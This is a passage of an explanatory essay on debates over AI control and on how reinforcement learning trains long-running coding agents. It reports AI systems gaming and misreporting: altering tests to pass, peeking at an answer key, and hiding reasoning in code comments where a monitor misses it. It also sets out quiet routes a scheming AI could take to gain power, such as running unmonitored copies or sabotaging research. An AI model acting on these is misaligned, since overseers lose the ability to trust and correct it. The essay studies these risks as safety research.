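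In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Being wrong for decades did little harm. But a company that wrongly decides its next model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that this could happen without any scheming, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Their paper therefore supports Wentworth's account of the danger but doesn't show that this danger is larger than the one from scheming.

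### How the argument looks in 2026

Carlsmith's distinction fits what AI has achieved in mathematics. In 2026 AI solved major open problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model it introduces scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is equally good whether it comes from an aligned model or a scheming one, so people don't have to trust the model that found it. They still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

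AI has done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

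Most of the faults were errors of judgement. The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' own, rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and carried on with the same approach.

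Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the best models, but a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults.

Wentworth's argument, however, depends on bad research that misleads people, and these papers misled no one. The human graders had no doubt that the work was poor. The automated reviewers had already raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Kirgis and colleagues therefore give strong evidence that agents lack judgement, but little evidence that the agents' bad research is persuasive. Their graders, though, had spent months on the same questions. A safety team reading about an unfamiliar problem, under pressure to approve a new model,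 would be easier to mislead.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, found an error in its own tests that is closer to what Wentworth has in mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do work that Epoch's staff normally do. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Epoch's staff caught the mistake, but someone who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

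In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness if a company wants models to review research by other models. The tasks come from a single organisation, and the shortfall may not last, since the best average in October was 65%, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. Another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), concludes from early evidence that it cannot.

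In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is good, but the evidence that it is growing is thinner. The essay relies mainly on the two rejected papers, which come from a study that all three helped to write, and one round of tests can't show a trend. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. They also disagree with Leike about what should come first, because they want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, with alignment as only one of them and more attention to helping society withstand harm.

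None of these studies compares the danger from unsound research with the danger from scheming, so they can't settle what share of the effort control deserves. They do suggest that a company could give models the experiments and proofs it knows how to check, but should keep people responsible for deciding what the results imply about the next model. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep most of those decisions in the early stages of automation anyway. But a model that does thirty times as much research will not make safety work thirty times faster if people still have to decide what all of it means.

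## The case that control could raise the risk or wrong the models

Leike and Wentworth think control may achieve too little, but neither claims that the world would be safer without it. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspects the world might be safer without control. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Kulveit presents the argument as a guess about how events will go, not a proof.

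### Warning shots

Kulveit argues that control makes little difference if companies are doing reasonably well at alignment, because it has little to stop. If they are failing, Kulveit expects that most of the AIs that control could stop would have failed to take over anyway, because the world already resists takeover by any single agent. An AI would find it as hard as anyone else does to overthrow the Chinese government, for example. But the failed attempts would have done enough damage to frighten people, which might have led governments to act and companies to work harder on alignment. Control would prevent these medium-sized incidents but not the attempts by models strong enough to beat both the controls and everyone else.

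Kulveit compares this to a dam that can hold back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year one. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

An attempt that a company stops could also alarm people if they heard about it. Kulveit expects them to hear very little, because a full account could ruin the company. The company would more likely announce that its safety systems had worked as designed. In aviation, people often knew about a problem long before anyone acted, and it took deaths for public regulation to replace leaving safety to each company.

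Kulveit's example from AI is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and sent some users threats and declarations of love in early 2023. This unsettled people outside the AI companies, and some of them wanted to "free Sydney". Kulveit guesses that proper controls would have prevented all of this.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that almost any measure to improve the Sydney chatbot's behaviour would also have prevented the incident, and that the incident had done little to make society respond. He expects that looking for misbehaviour makes useful evidence more likely. It would be surprising if the best way to get such evidence were to avoid looking, let AIs escape or sabotage something, and hope that the damage provoked a response before it became too great.

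Greenblatt also tried to describe an incident that would fit Kulveit's argument. In it, a weak AI escapes with less than a 1% chance of taking over, but its best strategy for gaining power causes obvious damage. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because an AI seeking power usually has quieter options. It could run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, sabotage alignment research, or plant flaws in the training of later models. People outside the company would see none of this, so without controls there might be no warning. Greenblatt thinks escape is the only case where catching the AI later could provoke a much stronger response, and even an escaped AI would probably avoid killing people until it had a good chance of winning.

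Kulveit thinks seeking power secretly is much harder than seeking it openly, and that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes. Without controls, incidents would range fairly smoothly from small to catastrophic. Controls would stop the clumsy attempts but leave the stealthy ones made by more capable models. Kulveit also distrusts predictions made by listing ways AI could go wrong.

Greenblatt's reply is stronger for a model that plans well, since such a model has strong reason to avoid a public accident. Most of the misbehaviour companies find today is unplanned, and the reply is weaker there. Controls may well prevent embarrassing incidents of this kind, but those incidents would mainly warn people about carelessness and might not make anyone take scheming more seriously.

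Greenblatt and Kulveit also disagree about what a company would do after catching a model misbehaving. Greenblatt told Filan that the company should stop, reconsider and tell the world, but allowed that hoping for a sensible response might be too optimistic. Kulveit doubts that any company would go as far as shutting down. A caught attempt can still provide better evidence than a press statement. Greenblatt suggested that the company could keep the model in a sealed test environment, let it believe it had escaped, and record what it did next. The record would give outsiders some idea of the harm the company had prevented, but only if they could see it, so Kulveit's objection is partly an argument for making companies publish what they catch.

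Another reader called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly allow a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit answered that the essay did not call for creating warning shots, and the reader replied that it did seem to call for not preventing them. In a separate discussion, Greenblatt raised the practical difficulty that nobody can tell beforehand whether an uncontrolled model will cause a useful scare or take over completely. A company that left a model uncontrolled to get a warning would have to know it was strong enough to frighten people but too weak to take over.

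### A climb that ends in a fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", make a more general case against safety measures. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk, which improves the grip. With the chalk the climber will get higher and then fall anyway, so a friend should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

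1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, nobody should add the safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, far more serious than Sydney or many of the incidents Kulveit has in mind. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't obviously make the instruments more dangerous later.

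One objection to the first premise is that safety can improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. The paper gives three reasons to doubt this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Each improvement gets harder as those measures approach perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. And even if, on average, AI's power to protect people keeps pace with its power to harm them, a brief period in which protection falls behind could be disastrous. Supporters of control can still hope that people will find a way to align later models, or stop building them. But they can't reject the premise by saying that control will always work, since they expect it to fail against strong enough models.

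They do better to deny the second premise. A footnote in the paper states it more exactly as the claim that ranking choices by how powerful AI will be at its first failure must give the same order as ranking them by how bad things will be overall. Controls can make the two rankings differ by limiting the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this point. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also give them something to grab during a fall, so a fall from higher up might do less harm. Similarly, a powerful agent restricted to one folder may do less damage than a weaker one that can open everything.

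The link also doesn't hold when more than one failure is possible. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can protect only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. The paper presents this kind of reply as a challenge to the third premise, but protecting the village does make the first attack bigger, as that premise predicts. The example contradicts the second premise, because it shows that a bigger first attack can come with a better overall outcome.

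In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini argues that anyone who calls a safety measure harmful should compare the chance of a safe outcome with and without it, counting every important outcome. The paper responds to the argument that alignment makes AI more useful to malicious people, but the same method applies to control. How powerful AI is when it first fails is only part of that comparison.

Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. Without controls, the early failure happens, and people respond in a way that prevents the later one with probability *q*. With controls, the early failure doesn't happen, and people use the extra time and whatever they learn from caught attempts to prevent the later one with probability *r*. The expected harm is 10 + 100(1 − *q*) without controls and 100(1 − *r*) with them, so controls reduce expected harm unless *q* exceeds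 *r* by 0.1 or more. If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, the expected harm is 60 without controls and 70 with them. If both are 0.3, it is 80 without controls and 70 with them.

If the later failure would do 1,000 units of harm, a gap of just over 0.01 is enough to make the controls worse. So when the later danger is very large, whether the controls help depends almost entirely on which is more likely to make people prevent it, a disaster or the extra time. Kulveit in effect claims that *q* is well above *r*. Cappelen and colleagues mention a reason to doubt this, which is that an early failure might be too mild to stop the climbing. They call this reply somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

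### Profit and the race

The value of the extra time depends on what companies do with it. Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, expects it to be very valuable and suggests dividing researchers about equally between alignment and control. Xu compares a company without controls to a hedge fund that hires trustworthy people, makes the office a pleasant place to work, and lets everyone take the trading strategies home on a USB stick.

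Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, objected in a comment on Xu's post that better controls make AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race to build it and makes a pause harder to arrange. Dai doesn't expect the controlled models to make up for this by solving alignment, because the hardest parts are philosophically confusing and people can't easily check the answers. Dai thinks companies would probably use the models to design controls for stronger models instead, and control would become more fragile with each round as the systems became more intelligent. The models might also persuade some researchers to trust alignment work that they shouldn't.

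Greenblatt doubts that control research has much economic effect. Greenblatt thinks it might have to bring powerful AI forward by something like six months in a five-year period, or a tenth, for the speedup to outweigh control's benefits. Even if everyone who might work on control worked on making AI more capable instead, Greenblatt guesses that they would speed it up by perhaps 5%, and their work on control should speed it up far less. Greenblatt accepts that control could increase the use of models that were obviously scheming, since a company would otherwise have little use for them. But a competent schemer would try to pass the company's tests, and the company might then use it with or without controls.

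Claude Code's auto mode now provides some evidence for the first step of Dai's argument. It makes agents more useful by sparing users most approval requests. It is weaker evidence that research on scheming models speeds up the race, because Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to build something similar even if nobody worried about scheming.

Controls might also give a company false confidence, leading it to build a model that the controls can't contain. Greenblatt agrees that companies might use control as an excuse to go ahead, but expects they would otherwise find another excuse. To make this excuse easier to expose, Greenblatt would prioritize better ways of testing controls over inventing new controls.

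Greenblatt thinks plenty of useful alignment research doesn't depend on philosophy. The aim would again be AIs trustworthy enough to take over the safety work. Huge amounts of AI labour could go into experiments on models deliberately made misaligned and tests in conceptual fields where people already know the answers. Greenblatt guesses that this could cut the risk of missing that target to a quarter. The guess isn't based on a calculation, and it depends on people being able to tell whether the AIs' judgement is good, the step Bowkis and colleagues consider unreliable.

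Control could also give people more time to arrange a pause. Greenblatt thinks it might be much easier to persuade people to stop when AI is close to dangerous, and that research on very powerful models would be more informative then. A pause at that point would also cost more, and would need agreement among more companies with more to gain by continuing. Another participant in the discussion complained that people who take up control rarely explain how the controlled models would bring about a pause or solve the hard parts of alignment, and more often think of new commercial uses. Dai's objection is strongest against a company that pursues commercial uses without such a plan, and weaker against one that has committed its controlled models to safety research and decided when to stop making them stronger.

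### Whether control wrongs the models

If models have interests of their own, control may be wrong even if it works. Filan pointed out that a control researcher may put a model in the same situation many times, question it about its motives and record everything it does. He asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt whether this resembled slavery.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, who study the moral status of AI, examined the conflict between AI safety and AI welfare in 2025. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such work counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms unless something justifies them. All four are standard tools of oversight. *AI Welfare Risks* (Moret, 2025) argues that AI systems in the near future may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour or training them with reinforcement learning could harm them. Moret describes the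 conflict with safety as partial.

Nobody knows whether any current model has interests. If some do, the objection would still apply to a company that gave up control and relied on alignment, because alignment modifies the model, which is on the same list of harms. Shlegeris similarly told Filan that control does not seem to make the models' situation much worse than other approaches to safety would. Shlegeris still saw perhaps a 2% chance of something drastically worse than factory farming if companies simply carried on. Greenblatt was less sure about that claim.

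They also suggested paying the models. A company could offer a model a share of its equity, wait ten years or more until people can understand the model's internals, and then examine the records. If the model had never tried to sabotage the company's work, it would receive the payment. The company could also explain the situation to the model, ask whether it was willing to work on those terms, and negotiate. Greenblatt guessed that most models would have no preference beyond the task at hand. The work might still make such a model suffer, but the company wouldn't be forcing it to act against its wishes.

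Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued that a model able to scheme could also negotiate. To scheme, it must recognise its situation and choose outputs that get it what it wants, and it could use the same abilities to respond to an offer. Part of a model might have preferences but be unable to influence what the model writes. Greenblatt compared such a part to a helpless prisoner, and considered its situation a serious moral problem but not a scheming risk.

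An offer of payment is better than none, but the model's acceptance would not prove much. Companies train models to be agreeable, and if a company has trained a model to sound content, the model's apparent contentment isn't good evidence of consent. The model would also have no way to enforce the promise of payment. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the view that people should give AI systems contract and property rights. People would be more willing to grant such rights if the rights also made humans safer.

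Greenblatt conceded that it would be much harder to justify using a model after catching it in egregious misbehaviour, because the company would then know that the model wanted something different. The concession is serious because control is most valuable when a company keeps using a model that really is misaligned. A defender of control can reply that letting such a model take over might be no better for other AIs. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a takeover could be even worse for AI welfare.

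*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by building AI that is provably not conscious. A company could then reset a model's memory or place it in a staged attack with fewer moral doubts. The proposal would not help with the models companies already use. Some experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* think a being can have welfare without subjective experience, as long as it has real goals or desires. If they are right, proving that a model is not conscious would not be enough to rule out wronging it.

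There may be practical reasons to treat models well, whatever their moral status. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) study "functional welfare", which is behaviour that resembles that of a being doing well or badly, and that varies with how well the model represents itself as doing at its goals. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it showed more signs of frustration, and the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

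These are preliminary results from one fairly small model, and they don't show that it felt anything. They do suggest that some control tests may miss what a model would do after hours of failure, because the red team starts each attempt with a fresh copy. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend giving models a history of successes and failures before testing them. *Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay on how the two fields relate, argues that many of the best measures for protecting AI systems also protect people, though it accepts that there are real conflicts.

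A model's concern for other models could also weaken control. A monitor that saw shutdown as a harm might have a motive to shield the agent it reviews. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises this possibility but notes that nobody has established such a link in current models.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The best test of Kulveit's argument would compare how people respond when a company catches a model with how they respond when a model causes public damage. Greenblatt's view gains support if companies publish detailed accounts of the attempts they stop, and companies then withdraw models or governments act. If caught attempts lead only to reassuring statements while public damage leads to new laws, that supports Kulveit. The incidents of 2026 allow a first comparison, but a fair one would have to account for how serious each incident was. Discovering that a model had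 secretly sabotaged research for months without visible damage would favour Greenblatt's view, because waiting for a public accident would not have exposed the sabotage.

The race objection can be tested against how companies use models after finding signs of misalignment. Dai's case would be stronger if companies kept selling those models because the controls were good, and put most of the resulting research into more capable successors. It would be weaker if controlled models produced alignment results that outside researchers could confirm, or if a company held back a stronger model when tests showed that its controls would fail.

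The moral objection would be stronger if a model consistently asked for less monitoring, gave up other things it sought in exchange, and had not been trained to make such requests. If the requests changed with the wording of the question, they would be weaker evidence that monitoring went against the model's wishes, although the model could still be suffering.

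## How reinforcement learning trains long-running agents

Developers need control partly because they don't know what aims their training produced. A model's aims and habits form over millions of attempts at tasks, and people read very few of those attempts.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned from them indirectly. A pretrained model can plausibly continue a solution or a program, but pretraining doesn't specifically reward correct answers. Many developers next train the model to imitate worked examples before using reinforcement learning.

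### Rollouts and rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, without the imitation stage, so it shows what reinforcement learning does almost on its own. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored the 512 answers for correctness and required format, and training then adjusted the model's weights. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

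The score is only as reliable as the check that produces it. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a known correct answer, and DeepSeek left out proofs because they were hard to check. The official tests for some of R1's programming problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write new tests and kept those that accepted known correct programs and rejected known faulty ones.

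DeepSeek avoided using a second model to judge answers to reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges. In one run, a judge model scored answers for helpfulness, and the scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests.

An agent's rollout is usually longer than a written answer, because it includes actions and their results. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding agent Composer 2 by pretraining the open model Kimi K2.5 further on code, then using reinforcement learning in settings that closely imitate its users' sessions. The agent can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, and a long task may take hundreds of these tool calls. It is rewarded for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Cursor used the same recipe for the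 next version, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### From a reward to a change in the model

Training turns rewards into changes to the model's weights through a calculation called the policy gradient. A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means choosing the next token. In symbols, the calculation is:

*g* = average of [ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) × *A* ]

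Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is the token the model chose next, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to that token. ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The advantage *A* measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected. Training averages over all the tokens in a batch and moves the weights a small step in the direction *g*. A positive advantage makes the chosen token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

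The expected result is the baseline. Suppose a model passes a task nine times in ten, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. With a baseline of 0.9, a pass has an advantage of only +0.1, while a failure has one of −0.9. The baseline makes the calculation less noisy without changing its average direction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average direction stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Pushing every possible token up in proportion to its probability therefore has no overall effect, so the baseline's contributions cancel out on average.

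Taking several steps on the same batch of rollouts can change a model too much and ruin what it has learned. In 2017, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues addressed this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced the method known as PPO. PPO compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model made the attempt. If *r* is the new probability divided by the old one, PPO tries to increase:

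min[ *rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ]

The "clip" function keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective stops increasing once its probability rises to 0.12, and if the advantage is negative, it stops increasing once the probability falls to 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets training still correct a probability that an update has moved the wrong way.

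Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. It scored 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without clipping or any other restraint, it scored −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task.

Clipping limits how much each round of training can change a token's probability, but it doesn't limit the total change. If the probability can rise by 20% a round, a token that starts at 0.01 could pass 0.5 after 22 rounds. Developers also set different limits. DeepSeek used an ε of 10 in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning because it had found that a lower value made training ignore too many tokens. An ε of 10 would let the same token reach 0.11 in one round.

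### Comparing attempts at the same task

PPO usually estimates the baseline with a second model, about as large as the one being trained, that predicts the final reward from an unfinished attempt. This takes a lot of memory and compute, and it works poorly for long reasoning because the model being trained may later reverse what it wrote at the start. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead has the model attempt each task several times and uses the mean reward of those attempts as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of models held in memory during training from three to two.

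GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. If *R* is the reward for one rollout, its advantage is:

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task eight times and two attempts pass the tests. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. If one passing attempt fixed the bug and the other altered the test, both still get +1.73, because the calculation uses only the reward.

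The advantage also depends on how many of the other attempts pass:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt passes by altering the test and the other seven fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the model cannot yet do honestly, including tasks that nobody can do because the tests are faulty. When all eight pass, the advantages are zero again, so training doesn't favor the honest passes, and any cheats in the group stay about as likely as before.

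Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues argue that the division gives too much weight to tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. The effect may be modest. In a simulation of 6,000 tasks, each represented by a single adjustable chance of success, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that tasks with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total push with the division and 14.3% without it.

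Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation because doing so can make the agent learn as much from a trivial fault as from breaking the code. This problem matters more when a reward has several parts. Suppose all eight attempts solve the task, but one loses 0.01 for its coding style. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only failure among the eight.

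The group method can only reward what the model already does occasionally. Some researchers therefore think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives evidence that this is not the full explanation, because training improved both the agent's average result and its best result over several attempts. In either case, the model has to use a cheat at least once before training can reinforce it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model then comes to aim for high scores or only repeats the cheat.

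### One reward for the whole attempt

A coding agent may write 40,000 tokens, about 30,000 words, in one rollout and receive a single reward at the end. Working out which tokens deserve credit for that reward is the problem of credit assignment. Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage rather than trying to solve this problem. If the agent altered the test in 50 tokens, the other 39,950 also get an advantage of +1.73, including any careful debugging and false starts.

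Training works anyway because it averages over many rollouts. Suppose that, in the group of eight, the agent read the documentation in one passing attempt and three failing ones. The pushes add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so training doesn't change how likely the agent is to read the documentation. The agent altered the test in one attempt, which passed, so altering it gets +1.73. It left the test alone in one passing attempt and six failing ones, so leaving it alone gets 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.73. In this group, training discourages leaving the test alone as strongly as it encourages altering it.

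This example is simplified to one group of equally long attempts. Over many groups, training will also reinforce honest work that often succeeds. But it reinforces whatever tends to accompany success, so a trick that always passes has a large advantage over an honest method that often fails.

One remedy is to reward the steps separately. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning, and each token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have adjusted scores of +1, +1 and −2, the tokens in the first step get 0, those in the second −1, and those in the third −2, so the faulty last step is penalized most. But the method needs a reliable judge of every step. By the time of R1, DeepSeek had stopped using model judges for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or whole answers.

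Developers can also penalise particular habits. Cursor penalised its agent for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. It also watched for new behaviours during training and sometimes added a reward to correct them. One such behaviour was writing long chains of thought in code comments, which a monitor that reads only the agent's designated reasoning would miss. Such corrections are useful, but they depend on someone noticing the habit. An agent that had learned to alter tests inconspicuously would continue to score well.

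### Why answers grow longer

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per question. DeepSeek first capped answers at 32,768 tokens and raised the cap to 65,536 at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped. The cap in *DeepSeekMath* a year earlier was 1,024 tokens. Over its training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reasoning examples DeepSeek later collected to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and about 7,400 in programming.

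Smaller models show the same trend. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), one model's answers grew from around 300 to over 1,200 tokens in 80 rounds of training, while its performance more than tripled.

Some of the growth in answer length is useful, because a model that writes more can check its work and try another approach. Length also depends on the token cap. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an attempt that hits the cap can receive no reward even when its reasoning is sound, so a low cap penalizes long answers. One project with a cap of 24,000 tokens settled at answers of about 9,000, and another with a cap of 16,000 settled at about 5,000. The projects differed in other ways, so the cap may not explain the whole difference.

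Writing longer answers does not by itself make a model reason better. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded a small model directly for longer answers. Its answers grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also found a model that filled its answers with repetition until it hit the length limit.

GRPO's formula may account for more of the growth. The original version divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 pushes each token down by 0.00058 if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favors the short ones, which get a stronger push per token.

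Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by length. At first, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Five widely used open-source versions of PPO had the same fault.

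*RL in Name Only* (2025) also supports the explanation. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. Together, these results make a good case that the formula lengthens wrong answers, but they don't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's output length came from it.

This remedy ran into problems with a much larger model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, at first without dividing by length because they wanted longer reasoning. The answers became excessively long and repetitive, and training grew unstable. They then retrained the original model on the newly trained model's shortest correct answers, with the redundant parts removed, and divided by length from then on to keep answers from growing without limit.

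Liu and colleagues removed the division to restrain length, while Tang and colleagues added it for the same purpose. Their experiments differ in too many ways to show which choice is right in general. For example, Tang's team also raised the length limit during the first stage and used a model several hundred times larger.

Cursor drops the division and penalizes effort directly. Its penalty counts tokens, tool calls and turns, and each extra unit adds less to it than the one before. A few unnecessary steps therefore matter on an easy task but hardly at all on one that takes hundreds. The penalty saves time and money and leaves a reviewer less to read, but it may also remove explanations the reviewer would have wanted, because it applies to useful and useless reasoning alike.

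### Training on work that outgrows the context window

A long task eventually produces more text than fits in the model's context window, and most of that text may be the results of tool calls. Developers handle this in several ways. *ACM* (2026) describes the simplest, which is to keep the agent's entire history and stop when the window is full. A sliding window drops the oldest text. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes masking, which condenses old tool results but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes summarising tool results once the model's context passes 80,000 tokens, and in some cases discarding the history and starting again.

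A larger context window helps but does not remove the need to summarise an agent's history. In *ReSum* (2025), summaries improved a search agent's results even with a 128,000-token window, because an agent without them had to stop when the window was full.

Some developers now train the model to write the summaries itself. Cassano and Rush describe Cursor's method in *Training Composer for longer horizons* (March 2026). The agent works until its context reaches a fixed length, 40,000 or 80,000 tokens in their tests. The software then inserts a short request to summarise the conversation. The model reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues from that summary plus a few items such as its plan and remaining tasks. It may do this several times on a hard problem.

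The final reward applies to every token the model produced, including the summaries. If the task succeeds, training makes both the actions and the summaries more likely. If it fails because a summary left out something essential, training makes that kind of summary less likely. *ContextPilot* (2026) describes an earlier method, SUPO, that likewise trains a model on its summaries and tool use together. *ECHO* (2026) sets out a general form in which one rollout becomes a chain of segments that each fit in the context window and all share one advantage. This makes the credit-assignment problem larger, because a single reward may have to cover far more text than the model can read at once.

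The method works well for Cursor. Its agent's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for summaries produced with carefully written instructions, and they halve the errors caused by shortening the context. But in *Agent-R1* (2025), a small model trained on school mathematics did worse with summaries than with a sliding window. A prompted model wrote those summaries, and the paper suggests that their poor quality was the problem, which is a reason to train models to summarise well.

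### What the summary leaves for a reviewer

A summary replaces text in the agent's context, but the developer can keep the original elsewhere. Keeping it matters greatly to a reviewer. In one of Cursor's tests, the agent worked for 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor, and summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. A monitor that received only the agent's current context would see just that summary of the earlier work.

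The Doom summary is clear and fairly candid. It lists what the agent had built, which errors it had fixed and what was still broken. It also records that the agent had rewritten part of vm.js, the program the user had supplied to run the finished game. After the change, reading from an invalid memory address returned zero, which the agent noted "can hide bugs". A reviewer might ask whether the agent should have changed that file, since the user would rely on it to test the game. The summary records that the original program had run out of memory, but it doesn't show whether the agent considered leaving the file alone or asking the user.

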